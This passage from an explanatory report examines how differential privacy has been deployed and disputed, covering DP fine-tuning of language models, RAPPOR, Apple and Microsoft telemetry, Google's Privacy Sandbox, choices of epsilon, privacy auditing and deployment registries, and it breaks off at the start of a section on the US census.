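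DP sometimes lowers accuracy substantially. *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) reports that Meta's LLaMA-3.2-1B scored 79.5% on MNLI after ordinary fine-tuning but 48.3% with DP at ε = 8. Guessing would score about 33%. On a second test, AG, the drop was smaller, from 90.1% to 77.1%. The difference from RoBERTa-large's results may come partly from the model and partly from tuning. Li and colleagues warn that DP results can range from near-useless to near the best known depending on settings such as batch size and learning rate, and that the usual settings for ordinary fine-tuning work badly for DP. A developer who doesn't know how to tune for DP might try it once, get a result like LLaMA's and give up.

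Hardware can also limit DP training. *Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (2026) fine-tuned a model of only 355 million parameters, but had to restrict DP training to the model's last two layers and its output stage because of GPU memory limits. The paper also found that a better mixture of public sources lowered the private model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by about 13% at ε = 1.

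A more basic objection is that "public" text contains private information. Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022), in *Position*, question whether anyone should call a model private when it was pretrained on text scraped from the web. People's addresses and medical details end up online without their consent, and a model can memorize them before the private fine-tuning begins. The *VaultGemma* report defends private pretraining on the same grounds, since fine-tuning with DP does not erase what a model has already memorized. Li and colleagues concede the problem and recommend more carefully curated public text, which would add further overhead.

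Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini also doubt that the good results will carry over to the settings where privacy matters most. Researchers usually test on data that resembles the public web, so the model has already learned most of what it needs from the first round of training, on public data. Hospital notes may look different, and the model would then have to learn more from the noisy stage. They also worry that the models that benefit most from public training are too large for people to run on their own devices. To use one, people must send their data to a company that can run it, and DP in training does not hide that data from the company.

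## Where companies adopted differential privacy and where they dropped it

In local DP, each user's device adds noise to its data before sending it, so the company never receives the true data. In central DP, which the town used for its count of patients, an organisation holds the exact records and adds noise only to what it releases. Google, Apple and Microsoft all chose local DP to learn how people use their software. With local DP, users don't have to trust the company or its security, but the statistics are much noisier than with central DP.

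### Randomized response in Chrome

Google's *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014) announced RAPPOR, a system for collecting statistics from the Chrome browser. RAPPOR builds on randomized response, a survey technique from the 1960s for sensitive questions. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) explains the idea with a version in which each respondent secretly flips a coin. They tell the truth if it lands tails, but if it lands heads they flip again and answer "yes" or "no" according to the second flip. Everyone therefore gives their true answer 75% of the time, and nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the person or the coin.

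Suppose 10,000 people answer and the truth is "yes" for 3,000 of them. About 2,250 of those 3,000 will say "yes", and so will about 1,750 of the other 7,000, for a total of about 4,000, or 40%. If Y is the share of "yes" answers, the estimate of the true share is 2(Y − 0.25), which gives the correct 30%. Someone whose true answer is "yes" is three times as likely to say "yes" as someone whose true answer is "no", so ε is ln 3, or about 1.1.

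RAPPOR has the browser store a randomized answer and reuse it, because an observer could average out the noise if the browser randomized the true answer afresh for each report. The browser first converts a setting, such as the address of the user's homepage, into a row of bits. For each bit, there is a probability f that the browser replaces it with the result of a coin flip. The browser stores the resulting row and uses it for every later report on that setting. It also adds fresh noise to each report, because an observer could use an unchanging row of bits to track the browser. Google then counts how often each bit is set across all reports and works out which addresses on a list of candidates best explain the totals.

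One early use of RAPPOR was to find malicious software that changes people's homepages without their consent. About 14 million users who had agreed to share statistics reported each day. RAPPOR could confirm fewer than 0.5% of 8,616 candidate addresses, but those accounted for about 85% of the homepages reported and included 31 domains that Google had not expected. This is probably enough for a security team that wants to find the biggest hijackers. The privacy was also strong. ε was about 0.53 for a single report and, by the formula Erlingsson and colleagues prove, about 2 for any number of reports on a homepage that stays the same.

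### Why local DP needs so many users

In central DP, the organisation adds one random number to the total. In local DP, every user adds their own, and these errors only partly cancel out. With the two coins, the typical error (standard deviation) in the estimated number of true "yes" answers is about 0.87√N for N people. At the same ε, central DP has a typical error of 1.3 people regardless of N.

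| People counted | Typical error, local DP | As a share of everyone | Typical error, central DP | As a share of everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 87 | 0.87% | 1.3 | 0.013% |
| 1,000,000 | 870 | 0.087% | 1.3 | 0.00013% |
| 100,000,000 | 8,700 | 0.0087% | 1.3 | 0.0000013% |

Local differential privacy (DP) needs data from about 45 million people to measure a proportion as precisely as central DP does with 10,000. The number of people needed grows with the square of the central sample, so matching central DP on 20,000 people would take about 180 million.

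Rare items are the hardest to detect. Erlingsson and colleagues calculate that, at an ε of ln 3, detecting an item that 1% of users have takes a million reports. An item that 0.1% have takes 100 million, and one that 0.01% have takes 10 billion, more than the world's population. In a trial, they collected the names of running programs from 10,133 Windows computers and could identify only ten programs, each with an estimated share of at least 2.5%.

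Local differential privacy requires trivial computation, since a phone only has to generate some random bits. Its overhead is almost entirely lost accuracy, which a company can make up for only by having an enormous number of users. That requirement alone rules it out for most companies.

### Apple and Microsoft

Apple has enough users for local DP, and it had a reason to accept the noise because it had promised not to read much of what people do on their phones. In 2017 it described using local DP to learn which emoji people type, which websites drain their batteries and which kinds of health data they record, though outside researchers thought its ε was too large. *Practitioners' Perspectives on a Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Nanayakkara, Ghazi and Vadhan, 2025) records that Apple uses the emoji counts to improve the keyboard's suggestions. Local DP can do this easily because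 Apple needs only a rough ranking of the most common emoji.

In April 2025 Apple extended the method to Apple Intelligence, its set of generative AI features. For Genmoji, which draws a new emoji from a written description, Apple queries phones about whether a particular phrase has appeared on them, and the phones send back noisy answers. Apple learns which phrases are popular but not who used them.

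Emails are harder because almost every email is unique, so counting them would reveal nothing even without noise. Apple instead has a language model write many artificial emails and converts each into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It sends the embeddings to phones whose owners have agreed to share analytics. Each phone compares them with a few of the owner's recent emails, picks the closest match and reports its choice with local DP, without sending the real emails. Local DP lets Apple estimate which artificial emails are picked most often, and Apple can use those to test and improve features such as email summaries.

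Microsoft used local DP for Windows. From 2017 it collected the time people spent in different apps, starting with volunteers who test early versions of Windows. Each device sends a single bit. If a person used an app for x hours out of a maximum of m, the device sends a 1 with probability

1/(e^ε + 1) + (x/m) · (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1)

At ε = ln 3, the probability of sending a 1 is 25% for someone who never opened the app and 75% for someone who used it the whole time, the same as with the two coins. Microsoft can estimate the average from the share of 1s. Microsoft gained less from DP than Apple did, because Windows was already sending it ordinary diagnostic data. The main benefit was probably a better answer to people who objected to Windows collecting data at all.

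### Publishing statistics from a central database

Other companies already hold exact data and use central DP to show some of it to outsiders. LinkedIn lets marketers ask which content its members engage with, and adds noise to the answers so that nobody can identify an individual through a series of narrow questions. Google used location data from Google Maps to publish changes in people's movements during the COVID-19 pandemic. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, publishes how many times people in each country view its pages.

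The Wikimedia release is an example of data that suits differential privacy. A person's reading history can reveal an illness or a political view, so it needs protection, but a page's total views in a country usually depend very little on any one reader. One practitioner interviewed by Nanayakkara and colleagues considered the release a good fit because it consists of simple counts rather than detailed cross-tabulations, but noted that Wikimedia does not keep persistent identifiers for its readers. If one reader appears under several identifiers, that reader's total privacy loss may exceed the stated limit.

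*Incompatibilities Between Current Practices in Statistical Data Analysis and Differential Privacy* (Snoke, Bowen and colleagues, 2024) argues that early deployments at companies such as LinkedIn, Google and Apple hid the limitations of differential privacy. Analysts there wanted to find broad patterns and didn't need to test hypotheses or calculate how uncertain each result was. Economists and other researchers need to do both, often with much smaller datasets.

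### How Chrome stopped using RAPPOR

Google ran RAPPOR on a large scale. *Prochlo* (Bittau, Erlingsson and colleagues, 2017) reports that dozens of engineers had used it for hundreds of purposes over three years, and that it processed up to billions of reports a day. But the paper also reports that developers had been unable to get a useful signal "in a substantial fraction of cases". This criticism is credible because several of the people who wrote the paper had worked on RAPPOR.

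They blame the noise first, which they found was about ten times larger in practice than in the theoretical best case. Among a billion reports, RAPPOR could therefore miss something that a million users had in common. In their example, an engineer wants to know which of 1,000 apps use which of 100 system functions, in order to remove the functions that nobody needs. Measuring all 100,000 possible combinations would take reports from a trillion users. Splitting the reports by function would cut this to 100 million users per function, but it would weaken the privacy guarantee by revealing which function each user's report was about.

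RAPPOR also didn't suit the way engineers work. Engineers normally look through individual records when something seems wrong, try out new questions and combine data from several sources. RAPPOR gave them only statistical estimates, for questions they had to choose in advance, and their usual tools didn't work on its data. Measurements were also difficult to set up and interpret.

Bittau and colleagues proposed sending encrypted reports through an intermediary that removes identifying details and mixes each report into a large batch. Because the batch hides who sent each report, each device can add much less noise, but users have to trust the intermediary.

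Google also weakened RAPPOR in some cases. Chromium, the open-source code on which Chrome is based, includes a lower noise level for measurements with fewer than 500,000 reports a day. Engineers could use it only with the privacy team's approval. At this level, the browser permanently replaces a bit with a coin flip 25% of the time, compared with 75% in the homepage study.

Chrome's engineers replaced RAPPOR with URL-Keyed Metrics (UKM), which adds no such noise. UKM records what happens on a page together with the page's address, for users who have agreed to share this. Kochi (2018), in *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, deleted the RAPPOR code for two outdated web features because Chrome was "now using UKM instead". According to *Differential privacy code removed from Chromium*, a post on the discussion site Tildes, Google finished removing RAPPOR in February, apparently of 2021. The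 post's writer looked for an official explanation and found none.

There is good evidence that noise made RAPPOR frustrating, but Google has not said that noise was why it ended. UKM gave engineers exact data that worked with normal tools, and either advantage might have been enough reason to switch. At about the same time, Google said it was expanding DP in Google Maps and its voice assistant, so it had not turned against DP in general.

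### Google's advertising tools

Google's Privacy Sandbox was a much larger attempt to replace exact data. It was meant to let Chrome do without third-party cookies, the small files that advertising companies use to recognise a browser across websites. Advertisers use them to find out whether someone who saw an advertisement later bought the product. The replacement for this purpose, Attribution Reporting, had the browser match the advertisement to the purchase and send a limited, noisy report. A second tool, Private Aggregation, produced noisy totals from data across many sites.

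Google abandoned most of this work in October 2025. Google (2025) lists Attribution Reporting for removal from Chrome, along with the Aggregation Service, which computed the noisy totals. Google is also removing the Android version. Google's *Intent to Deprecate and Remove* scheduled the removal of Private Aggregation for Chrome 150. The noisy totals were to stop earlier, by late December 2025, and Google told companies that still needed them to use debug reports until the removal. These reports show individual contributions in readable form, so for the last few months exact data again replaced differential privacy.

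Google cited low adoption and industry feedback about how much value the tools would provide. Advertising companies had complained for years about lost detail, delayed reports, slower page loading and the expense of rebuilding their systems. To use the Aggregation Service, for instance, a company had to run Google's software on special secure hardware in the cloud. In 2024 the IAB Tech Lab, which sets technical standards for online advertising, concluded that the Sandbox made many routine tasks impossible or less effective.

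The UK's Competition and Markets Authority was concerned instead about competition, and its objection would have applied even if the tools had added no noise. Google sells advertising itself and knows a great deal about its own users, so if Chrome blocked cookies, Google's competitors would lose far more information than Google would. In 2022 the regulator accepted legally binding commitments from Google not to favour its own business, and supervised the project until October 2025.

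For some reports, noise was a very small part of the overhead. When someone clicked on an ad, the advertiser could get a report on that click with one of eight codes for what the person did next. At Chrome's default ε of 14, the browser replaced the true report with a random one about 0.24% of the time. An advertiser would hardly notice this, but would notice the limit of eight codes and the wait of days for the report. Noise mattered more in the aggregated totals, especially for small advertisers.

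The decisive event was probably Google's announcement in April 2025 that it would keep third-party cookies in Chrome. Advertisers could then keep their exact data by doing nothing, while switching meant paying engineers to build a system around new tools that gave them less information. Few would have switched even if the tools had added no noise to the data.

### What practitioners object to

*Lessons Learned* (Munilla Garrido, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with a small sample of 24 practitioners at nine large and small companies that had not deployed DP. Nineteen were analysts or engineers, and five were data stewards, who decide who may see which data. The analysts said they needed about 98% accuracy on average for most uses, and nobody gave a figure below 95%. Some needed exact results, for example to find defective parts or report finances, and one was scared of noise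 because his pay depended on being right. Others who were only exploring an idea hardly cared about accuracy.

Central DP can meet a 98% accuracy requirement for a single count, even in fairly small groups. At ε = 1, the count is within 3 of the true value 95% of the time, so the error is under 2% for any group of more than 150 people. The requirement is harder to meet when analysts run many queries. The analysts each ran about 50 database queries a week on average, and about 30% of these asked for totals or averages. If an analyst's 15 such queries in a week were all counts and shared a privacy budget of ε = 1, each group would need about 2,250 people. If a whole year's queries shared it, each group would need about 117,000. Better accounting with a small δ could reduce the yearly figure to about 15,000, which a company with millions of customers could manage for its main statistics but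 not for detailed ones.

Most of the other queries retrieved individual records, which DP cannot provide. Analysts wanted them to correct errors, check that the data made sense and find out why a model was failing. The complaints about RAPPOR were similar, and a more accurate noise mechanism would not solve this problem.

The same analysts also described long waits for data, which DP might shorten. At the large companies, they typically waited one to two weeks for permission to use a new dataset, and a first request for data held in another country could take nine months. Most said they would welcome noisy queries if that meant less bureaucracy. Munilla Garrido and colleagues conclude that better software could make DP practical for many companies, and list seven gaps in the existing tools. The analysts barely mentioned computing power, but none of their companies had deployed DP, so they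 would not have known how much it requires.

Klymenko, Meisenbacher and colleagues (2025), in *We are not Future-ready*, interviewed 25 AI developers in Europe in the summer of 2024. Most knew about privacy techniques, but they reported very little use of any beyond basic ones such as anonymization. The obstacles included high cost, slow speed and less useful results. The interviews covered 18 techniques, so some of the complaints about speed may concern techniques other than differential privacy, such as computing on encrypted data, which is far slower than adding noise to a count.

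People who have deployed DP tend to talk about the expertise it requires. Amin and Vassilvitskii (2024), in *Practical Considerations for Differential Privacy*, argue that DP was supposed to spare organisations from difficult judgements about privacy but in practice requires them. Someone has to decide, for example, whether to protect a person, a household or a single day's activity, and how much any one of them may contribute. Schneider, Bailie and Iacobucci (2025), in *Why Data Anonymization Has Not Taken Off*, add that most deployments have needed new methods developed by leading researchers. A company can buy encryption off the shelf, but it usually has to design its DP system for a particular dataset. Unlike Munilla Garrido and colleagues, they doubt that better software will do much to change this.

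Across these studies, lost accuracy, loss of access to individual records and lack of expertise come up much more often than computation. The studies can't show how often each obstacle stops a project, because they are mostly interviews with a couple of dozen people, many of whom the researchers found through personal contacts. *We Need a Standard* (2025) describes earlier interviews with only 11 people, at seven organisations, who had deployed DP.

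### Whether DP has to open up new data

One explanation is that companies adopt DP when it gives them data they could not otherwise collect or share, and reject it when it would replace exact data they already use. Apple could not read people's emails, so a noisy summary was better than nothing. LinkedIn and Wikimedia could publish statistics that would have been risky to release exactly. Advertisers, however, already had cookies, and Chrome's engineers stopped using RAPPOR once they had UKM. Schneider and colleagues observe that most companies still prefer to analyse real customer data in a secure cloud system.

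Gboard is an exception, because Google added DP to models it was already training on what people typed. The US Census Bureau also switched to DP in 2020 for statistics it had been publishing for decades.

American tax records are an exception in the other direction. Very few researchers can use them, because applicants must be US citizens, compete for a place in a selective programme and then wait months for clearance. Bowen, Snoke and colleagues, in *The Case for Researching Applied Privacy Enhancing Technologies*, describe a project to let many more people send questions to a server that would return answers with DP. New access like this should make noise acceptable. Averages and percentiles worked well, but regression, the standard method for separating the effects of several factors, did not. Either the noise made the margins of error too wide to support any conclusion, or the method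 understated them and gave misleading results.

More than 1,000 economists replied to a survey of American Economic Association members. Most had little tolerance for errors caused by differential privacy and would rather go without the data than accept results that might lead to a wrong policy decision. Professional incentives probably contribute, since a journal may reject a paper that relies on noisy results.

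Schneider and colleagues argue that DP works when the question is much broader than the person it protects, which fits both Gboard and the tax records. A keyboard needs common phrases, which millions of people type. A tax economist may need to compare small groups of similar households while controlling for a dozen other factors, and Snoke and colleagues point out that each extra factor in a regression adds noise to the result the economist cares about. RAPPOR also fits the rule, because it found the most common homepages but could not match apps to system functions.

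But the breadth of the question doesn't fully explain which companies adopted differential privacy, because advertisers with huge campaigns could have tolerated noise in their totals and still had no reason to give up cookies. Companies seem to adopt it only when they have a broad question and something discourages them from using the exact data, such as a law, a public promise or the risk of a scandal. Google was already using Gboard data, but it faced such an obstacle because researchers had shown that they could recover what people typed.

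Companies also adopt DP for publicity, which makes the record harder to interpret. Apple, LinkedIn and Microsoft all advertise their use of DP, and Schneider and colleagues think that companies often adopt such techniques for their brand. Nanayakkara and colleagues cite a survey that found at least 42 deployments, but it could count only those described in a paper or blog post. Companies have much more reason to announce that they have started using DP than that they have stopped. RAPPOR's removal became known because Chromium's code is public, but a company with closed code could drop DP without outsiders noticing.

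## Disputes over the privacy budget

A company can advertise differential privacy while giving up almost no accuracy, because the definition allows any finite ε. If the town publishes its count of patients at ε = 10, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.14, and rounding the published figure to the nearest whole number gives the true count 99.3% of the time. At ε = 1, rounding gives the true count 39% of the time.

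### What a large ε allows

With a privacy budget of ε, one person's record can make a result at most e^ε times as likely. That factor is about 2.7 at ε = 1, 148 at ε = 5 and 22,000 at ε = 10. Suppose one resident in 1,000 has an illness, and an attacker wants to know whether a particular resident has it. At ε = 1, a published count of cases can raise the attacker's estimate from 0.1% to at most 0.27%. At ε = 10, the count could raise it to as much as 96%.

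These figures are worst-case limits. *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy* (2025) explains that ε measures the most an algorithm can leak about one person under any possible attack, and that the actual leak may be much smaller. With randomized response, however, the limit is exact. A phone that answers a yes-or-no question at ε = 10 gives the wrong answer about once in 22,000 reports, so anyone who sees the report can be almost certain of the true answer.

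In draft guidelines on differential privacy, NIST (2023) wrote that an ε of 1 or less gives strong protection in most cases. NIST was less sure about values between 1 and 20, which many deployments use. Experiments had shown that values near the top of this range don't always protect people, but the level of protection seemed to depend heavily on the situation.

### What researchers found in Apple's software

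When Apple announced in 2016 that it would use local DP, it did not say what ε it had chosen. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, worked it out by decompiling Apple's code, tracing it as it ran, and editing its configuration files to see what changed.

Each item that a Mac sent to Apple had an ε of 1 or 2, which is in line with academic practice. But a device could send several items a day. The settings allowed two new words at ε = 2 each, and ten links into apps, one emoji and one search item at ε = 1 each, for a total of 16 a day. Macs did not yet report the links, so their actual limit was 6. On iPhones with iOS 10, the limit was 14.

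The software also renewed this budget every day and carried over any unused amount. Someone who typed no emoji for 20 days could then have 20 emoji reported within two days. At 16 a day, the total privacy loss could reach 5,840 after a year, which is too high to provide any meaningful formal guarantee.

Apple could change the settings without telling anyone. Between two minor versions of macOS, it doubled the number of new words it collected each day. A test version of iOS 11 raised the daily limit on privacy loss by at least 29. Tang and colleagues praised Apple for deploying differential privacy, but asked it to publish its settings and let users adjust them.

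Apple objected that the researchers had added up the values for every type of data on the assumption that someone could piece the data together, according to AppleInsider's *Apple's 'differential privacy' still collects too much specific data, study says*. The company also said that it collects data only from people who opt in, rejects IP addresses and limits how long it stores the data. Apple's *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, published in December 2017, adds that Apple's servers discard any link between records, so the company cannot tell whether an emoji and a website came from the same person.

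If the servers work this way, nobody can combine one person's reports, and a daily total of 16 overstates the danger. The difference can be large. When Google collects new words for Gboard, each word has an ε of 10 for someone who sees the individual report, but only 0.32 for someone who sees the combined result. But users have to trust Apple about what happens on its servers, and local DP is meant to make that trust unnecessary. If someone broke into the servers and could link the reports, only the noise added on the phone would still protect users.

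Apple published settings for the finished iOS 11 in *Differential Privacy*, a short technical overview. It gives an ε of 4 for each emoji, whereas Tang and colleagues had found 1 in the older software. If each feature has its own daily limit, the figures in the overview add up to 38 a day for someone who uses all of them. AppleInsider had attributed the test version's total of 43 to normal testing, but this total is not much lower.

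### One word, one day or one person

A value of ε means little unless the publisher also says what it protects, which NIST calls the unit of privacy. The unit may be a single event (such as typing one word), everything a person does in a day, or all of a person's data.

Apple's QuickType feature, for example, learns new words from what people type. The overview lists an ε of 4 per word and a limit of two words a day. The table shows the total ε over longer periods under basic composition.

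| What the guarantee covers | Words sent | Total ε | e^ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| One word | 1 | 4 | 55 |
| One person's words for a day | 2 | 8 | 3,000 |
| One person's words for 30 days | 60 | 240 | about 10^104 |
| One person's words for a year | 730 | 2,920 | about 10^1268 |

The phone adds the same noise in every row, and Apple could correctly describe this system as having an ε of either 4 or 2,920. The more refined accounting that Steinke describes would hardly reduce the yearly figure, because it lowers the total much only when each separate ε is small.

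If Apple promised each person a total of ε = 4 for the whole year, each word could have an ε of only about 0.0055. A phone sending one bit per word would have to flip that bit 49.9% of the time, making it almost as random as a coin toss. Apple would need more than 100,000 times as many reports for the same accuracy, far more than its hundreds of millions of users could supply.

The period over which ε is measured can also reverse a comparison between two systems. In *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*, on his blog, Desfontaines compares a system with ε = 0.2 per user per day to one with ε = 3 per user per month. The daily system protects any single day better, but its total ε reaches 6 over 30 days, so the monthly system protects the whole month better. He warns against using the list to rank organisations, since it doesn't show how sensitive the data are, how long they are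 kept or who can see them.

Readers can easily miss which unit of data ε protects. Google once shared data on people's movements with researchers at ε = 0.66, which looks strong. The unit was whether a person had travelled between two particular areas in a particular week, so someone who made many different trips had much less protection. The paper did not say this explicitly, but a later clarification did, after other researchers pointed it out. Wikimedia was more open about the same problem when it released its older page-view data at ε = 1. Its unit was 300 page views a day for data up to early 2017 and 30 a day for the next six years. Even "user" is ambiguous, because it can mean a device, an account or a household. If it means a device, a person with two phones may get half the protection.

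### The critics' case

Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020), in *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, argue that companies use the method for purposes it cannot serve. Its inventors meant it for statistical questions about a database, but Apple and Google apply it to each user's own record, which requires far more noise. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider an ε of 1 or less necessary for a meaningful guarantee, but at that level such records are likely to be of very little use. If ε is large enough to keep the records useful, the guarantee "completely fades away". They cite Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, who called values as high as 14 pointless.

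A small ε can still give useful data when a company has enough users and asks a broad question. RAPPOR, for example, found the most common homepages with an ε of about 0.5 per report.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues are more convincing about repeated collection, which they consider a worse problem than large budgets. Apple adds up a person's privacy losses only within one day, and Google's lifetime limit for RAPPOR covers only values that stay the same. Reports from different days still concern the same person, so ignoring the earlier ones understates the total loss by orders of magnitude. A company can reply that it never promised more than protection for an event or a day, but few people would understand that from Apple's overview, which says the technique lets Apple learn about its users as a group "without learning about individuals".

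They also criticise DP in machine learning, pointing out that some researchers who use DP-SGD set δ at around 1 divided by the number of records, which is too large to rule out publishing somebody's full record. This is a fair criticism of the reported δ, but DP-SGD doesn't publish records at random, and the same training run also satisfies the definition at much smaller values of δ, with a somewhat larger ε. They also object that in federated learning all the records on a phone belong to one person, so hiding a single record achieves little. Developers can avoid that problem by protecting everything a user contributes, as Google did for Gboard.

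*Differential privacy at the end of the rainbow*, a commentary from the privacy professionals' association IAPP, accepts the same dilemma but blames the researchers. It argues that a strongly private setting would have made Apple's data useless, and that academics should stop presenting differential privacy as workable until they can build a system that is both private and useful. Gboard's next-word models have since weakened this argument, at least for organisations with Google's resources.

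### How much an attacker can really learn

Defenders of larger budgets reply that actual attacks do much worse than the bound allows. The usual test is membership inference, in which an attacker guesses whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The attacker can err by naming someone who was not in the data or by missing someone who was. Random guessing cannot bring both error rates below 50%.

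In *Goodbye (ε,δ), hello μ!*, a 2026 guest post on Desfontaines's blog, Kulynych calculates how low these error rates can go for an algorithm that adds Gaussian noise with ε = 2 and δ = 10⁻⁵. If only those two numbers were known, an attacker might get both error rates down to about 12%. But the algorithm also satisfies infinitely many other pairs of ε and δ, and combining them shows that the best possible attack has error rates of about 40%, which is not much better than guessing.

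The gap is wider at higher values of ε. For a model trained with DP-SGD at ε = 8, ε and δ alone would allow an attack that errs only about once in 3,000 guesses, but the exact calculation gives error rates of around 20%. The calculation is better evidence than a failed attack because its limit applies to every attacker who sees only what the analysis assumes, including attackers cleverer than those already tested.

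An ε of 8 therefore gives meaningful but not strong protection for DP-SGD. An attacker who starts with even odds of guessing whether a person's record is in the training data could be right about four times out of five. Many patients would find that unacceptable for a model trained on the records of a clinic for a stigmatised disease, where being in the data reveals the diagnosis.

Kulynych's argument is also much weaker for local DP. He notes that his preferred measure cannot describe randomized response precisely, and the pessimistic reading of ε is correct for that mechanism. Khavkin and Toch (2025), in *Differential Privacy Configurations in the Real World*, compared 12 local deployments with 38 central ones and found that the local ones used significantly higher values of ε. So companies tend to choose the largest values where the worst-case reading is most accurate. Their main defence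 of those values is the one Apple gave, that nobody can link the reports.

Kulynych recommends replacing ε and δ with a single number, μ, which is the distance between the centres of two bell curves that each have a standard deviation of 1. For an algorithm with a given μ, working out whether someone's data was used is at least as hard as telling which curve a single random draw came from. The DP-SGD model with ε = 8 has a μ of 1.57. Reporting μ would prevent some misleading comparisons. For example, Gaussian noise with ε = 6 and δ = 10⁻⁵ gives less privacy than Gaussian noise with ε = 8 and δ = 10⁻⁹, though most readers would assume the opposite. The position paper behind the post, *Gaussian DP for Reporting Differential Privacy Guarantees in Machine Learning* (2025), found that μ described the guarantee very well in three cases, one of which was the US census.

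### Auditing a claimed guarantee

All of these calculations assume that the software does what its developer says. An auditor can test this with an attack. In the simplest version, the auditor trains many models with a certain example in the data and many without it, then has the attack guess which are which. If the attack flags a share T of the models that used the example and a share F of those that did not, the definition of differential privacy requires

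ε ≥ ln((T − δ) / F)

Suppose the attack flags 20% of the models trained on the example and 1% of the others. Then ε must be at least ln 20, or about 3. If the developer claimed an ε of 2, the claim is false, probably because of a bug in the code or a mistake in the analysis.

If the developer claimed 8, the audit neither contradicts nor confirms the claim, because the real loss could be 3 or the attack could be a poor one. To show that the loss reaches 8, an attack would need T to be about 3,000 times F, for instance by flagging 30% of the models trained on the example and one in 10,000 of the rest. Measuring such a low rate takes tens of thousands of training runs, which nobody can afford for a large model. Simple audits can therefore catch false claims of strong privacy but are little use for checking claims of weak privacy.

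In a post listed on his blog, *Ted is writing things*, Desfontaines reports that a new approach to auditing found a number of bugs in differential privacy software libraries. NIST's draft says that even a correct algorithm protects nobody if an intruder can access the raw data, so a buyer has to check the security of the whole system as well as ε.

### How organisations choose ε

Khavkin and Toch collected the values of ε that companies, governments and academics have reported. The median was 2.7 for companies, 5.8 for governments and non-profits, and 0.1 for academic papers. These medians mix different units, because Khavkin and Toch converted figures for continuous collection to a daily ε where they could but left one-off releases as they were. The gap between academics and everyone else is still too large for the mixed units to explain. For simple counts, academic papers commonly use values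 between 0.05 and 0.2, while Apple used 8 for its count of websites that play videos automatically.

Academics lose little by choosing a small ε because nobody has to use their results, but companies have to use theirs. Khavkin and Toch looked for the reasons behind the choice of ε in 32 commercial deployments. Nine had tuned ε by weighing privacy against accuracy, and five had set it to meet a target fixed in advance, in some cases a maximum error. Only four cited a policy, a regulation or an ethical rule, and eight gave no reason. Microsoft, one of the four, limits each user's privacy loss to ε = 4 over six months when it trains models.

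There is fairly direct evidence that overhead affects how much protection people get, even where a company has already decided to use differential privacy. For about half of the companies that gave a reason, the accuracy they needed helped set the level of privacy. Similarly, four of the ten deployments by governments and non-profits set ε to meet a fixed target. Khavkin and Toch also found that ε has been rising in both groups, as organisations try to support more complex or frequent analyses.

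### Guidelines and registries

In 2019, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Nitin Kohli and the legal scholar Deirdre Mulligan proposed a public "Epsilon Registry" as a remedy, in a paper subtitled *Expose Your Epsilons!* Organisations would record in it how they use differential privacy and which settings they chose. Dwork, who co-invented differential privacy, told Harvard SEAS in *Privacy Goes Public With New Database* that after 20 years of talks, the first question from a general audience is always how to choose ε. She answers that this is a policy decision, so mathematics cannot settle it.

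In March 2025, NIST published the final version of *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), which is meant to help organisations judge claims about differential privacy, such as a software vendor's promise that nobody could be re-identified. The guidelines may help a buyer ask for ε and the unit of privacy, but they do not require anyone to publish either.

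In December 2026, Desfontaines's list of organisations' disclosures contained 26 projects that had published both their settings and their unit. The ε values he gives run from 0.1, for a one-off Wikimedia release about Russian editors, to 34.9, for LinkedIn's tool for marketers. Each query to the LinkedIn tool has an ε of only 0.15, but one marketer can run enough of them in a month to reach 34.9. Another 15 projects had left out some of the information. Google, for example, reported an ε "in the hundreds" for a model that helps people select text on Android phones, but didn't give the exact number or the unit.

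OpenDP, a Harvard-based project that builds open-source privacy software, announced a more formal registry in *Launching the Differential Privacy Deployments Registry* (2025). The registry is a public database, and its prototype held 21 deployments. Organisations report their own deployments. According to OpenDP's *Deployments Registry*, entries are sorted into tiers by how much detail the organisation has disclosed, and a high tier doesn't mean that the protection is good.

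NIST has proposed hosting the registry. *A Community-Driven Differential Privacy Deployment Registry* (Altman, Ayalde and colleagues, 2025), a draft that NIST published for comment, sets out the plan. In February, *Launching a Community-Driven Registry for DP Deployments* (Howarth, 2026) gave a provisional launch date of around August, but in April Harvard SEAS reported that NIST had not yet made a final decision.

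Altman and colleagues hope that comparison will push organisations towards stronger protection, because regulators and the public could ask why one company offers less than another. But a registry could also make a large ε look normal if everyone copies the last published number. Altman and colleagues observe that engineers already treat the few published values as benchmarks. Citing earlier releases by others, Israel's Ministry of Health aimed for a total ε below 10 for its data on births and ended up at 9.98. Apple defended its values as consistent with those proposed by researchers, but one of the two papers it cited came partly from the team behind Google's RAPPOR.

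Participation in the registry is also voluntary, so a company with an embarrassing ε can stay out. Companies had the same incentive before the registry existed, and it matters because outsiders can use ε to spot weak protection only if the company discloses the number. The energy-data company Recurve reported an ε of 0.843 for a release of household electricity data. It also published its method, so Desfontaines could check the arithmetic. Desfontaines found that Recurve had used the wrong formula and calculated the correct value as 4.72. Apple had published nothing comparable in 2016, and Tang and colleagues spent months taking its software apart to find out how much privacy it offered.

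## The US census: adoption in 2020, prohibition in 2026

The US Census Bureau used differential privacy for the 2020 census, and in June 2026 the Department of Commerce, which oversees the Bureau, prohibited the method. Unlike Apple and Google, the Bureau is a government agency, and a law known as Title 13 forbids it to publish data that would identify a person or business. Employees who disclose someone's answers can go to prison for up to five years. The Bureau also has to publish detailed statistics, because states use them to draw voting districts and the federal government uses them to distribute money.

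### Why the Bureau abandoned record swapping

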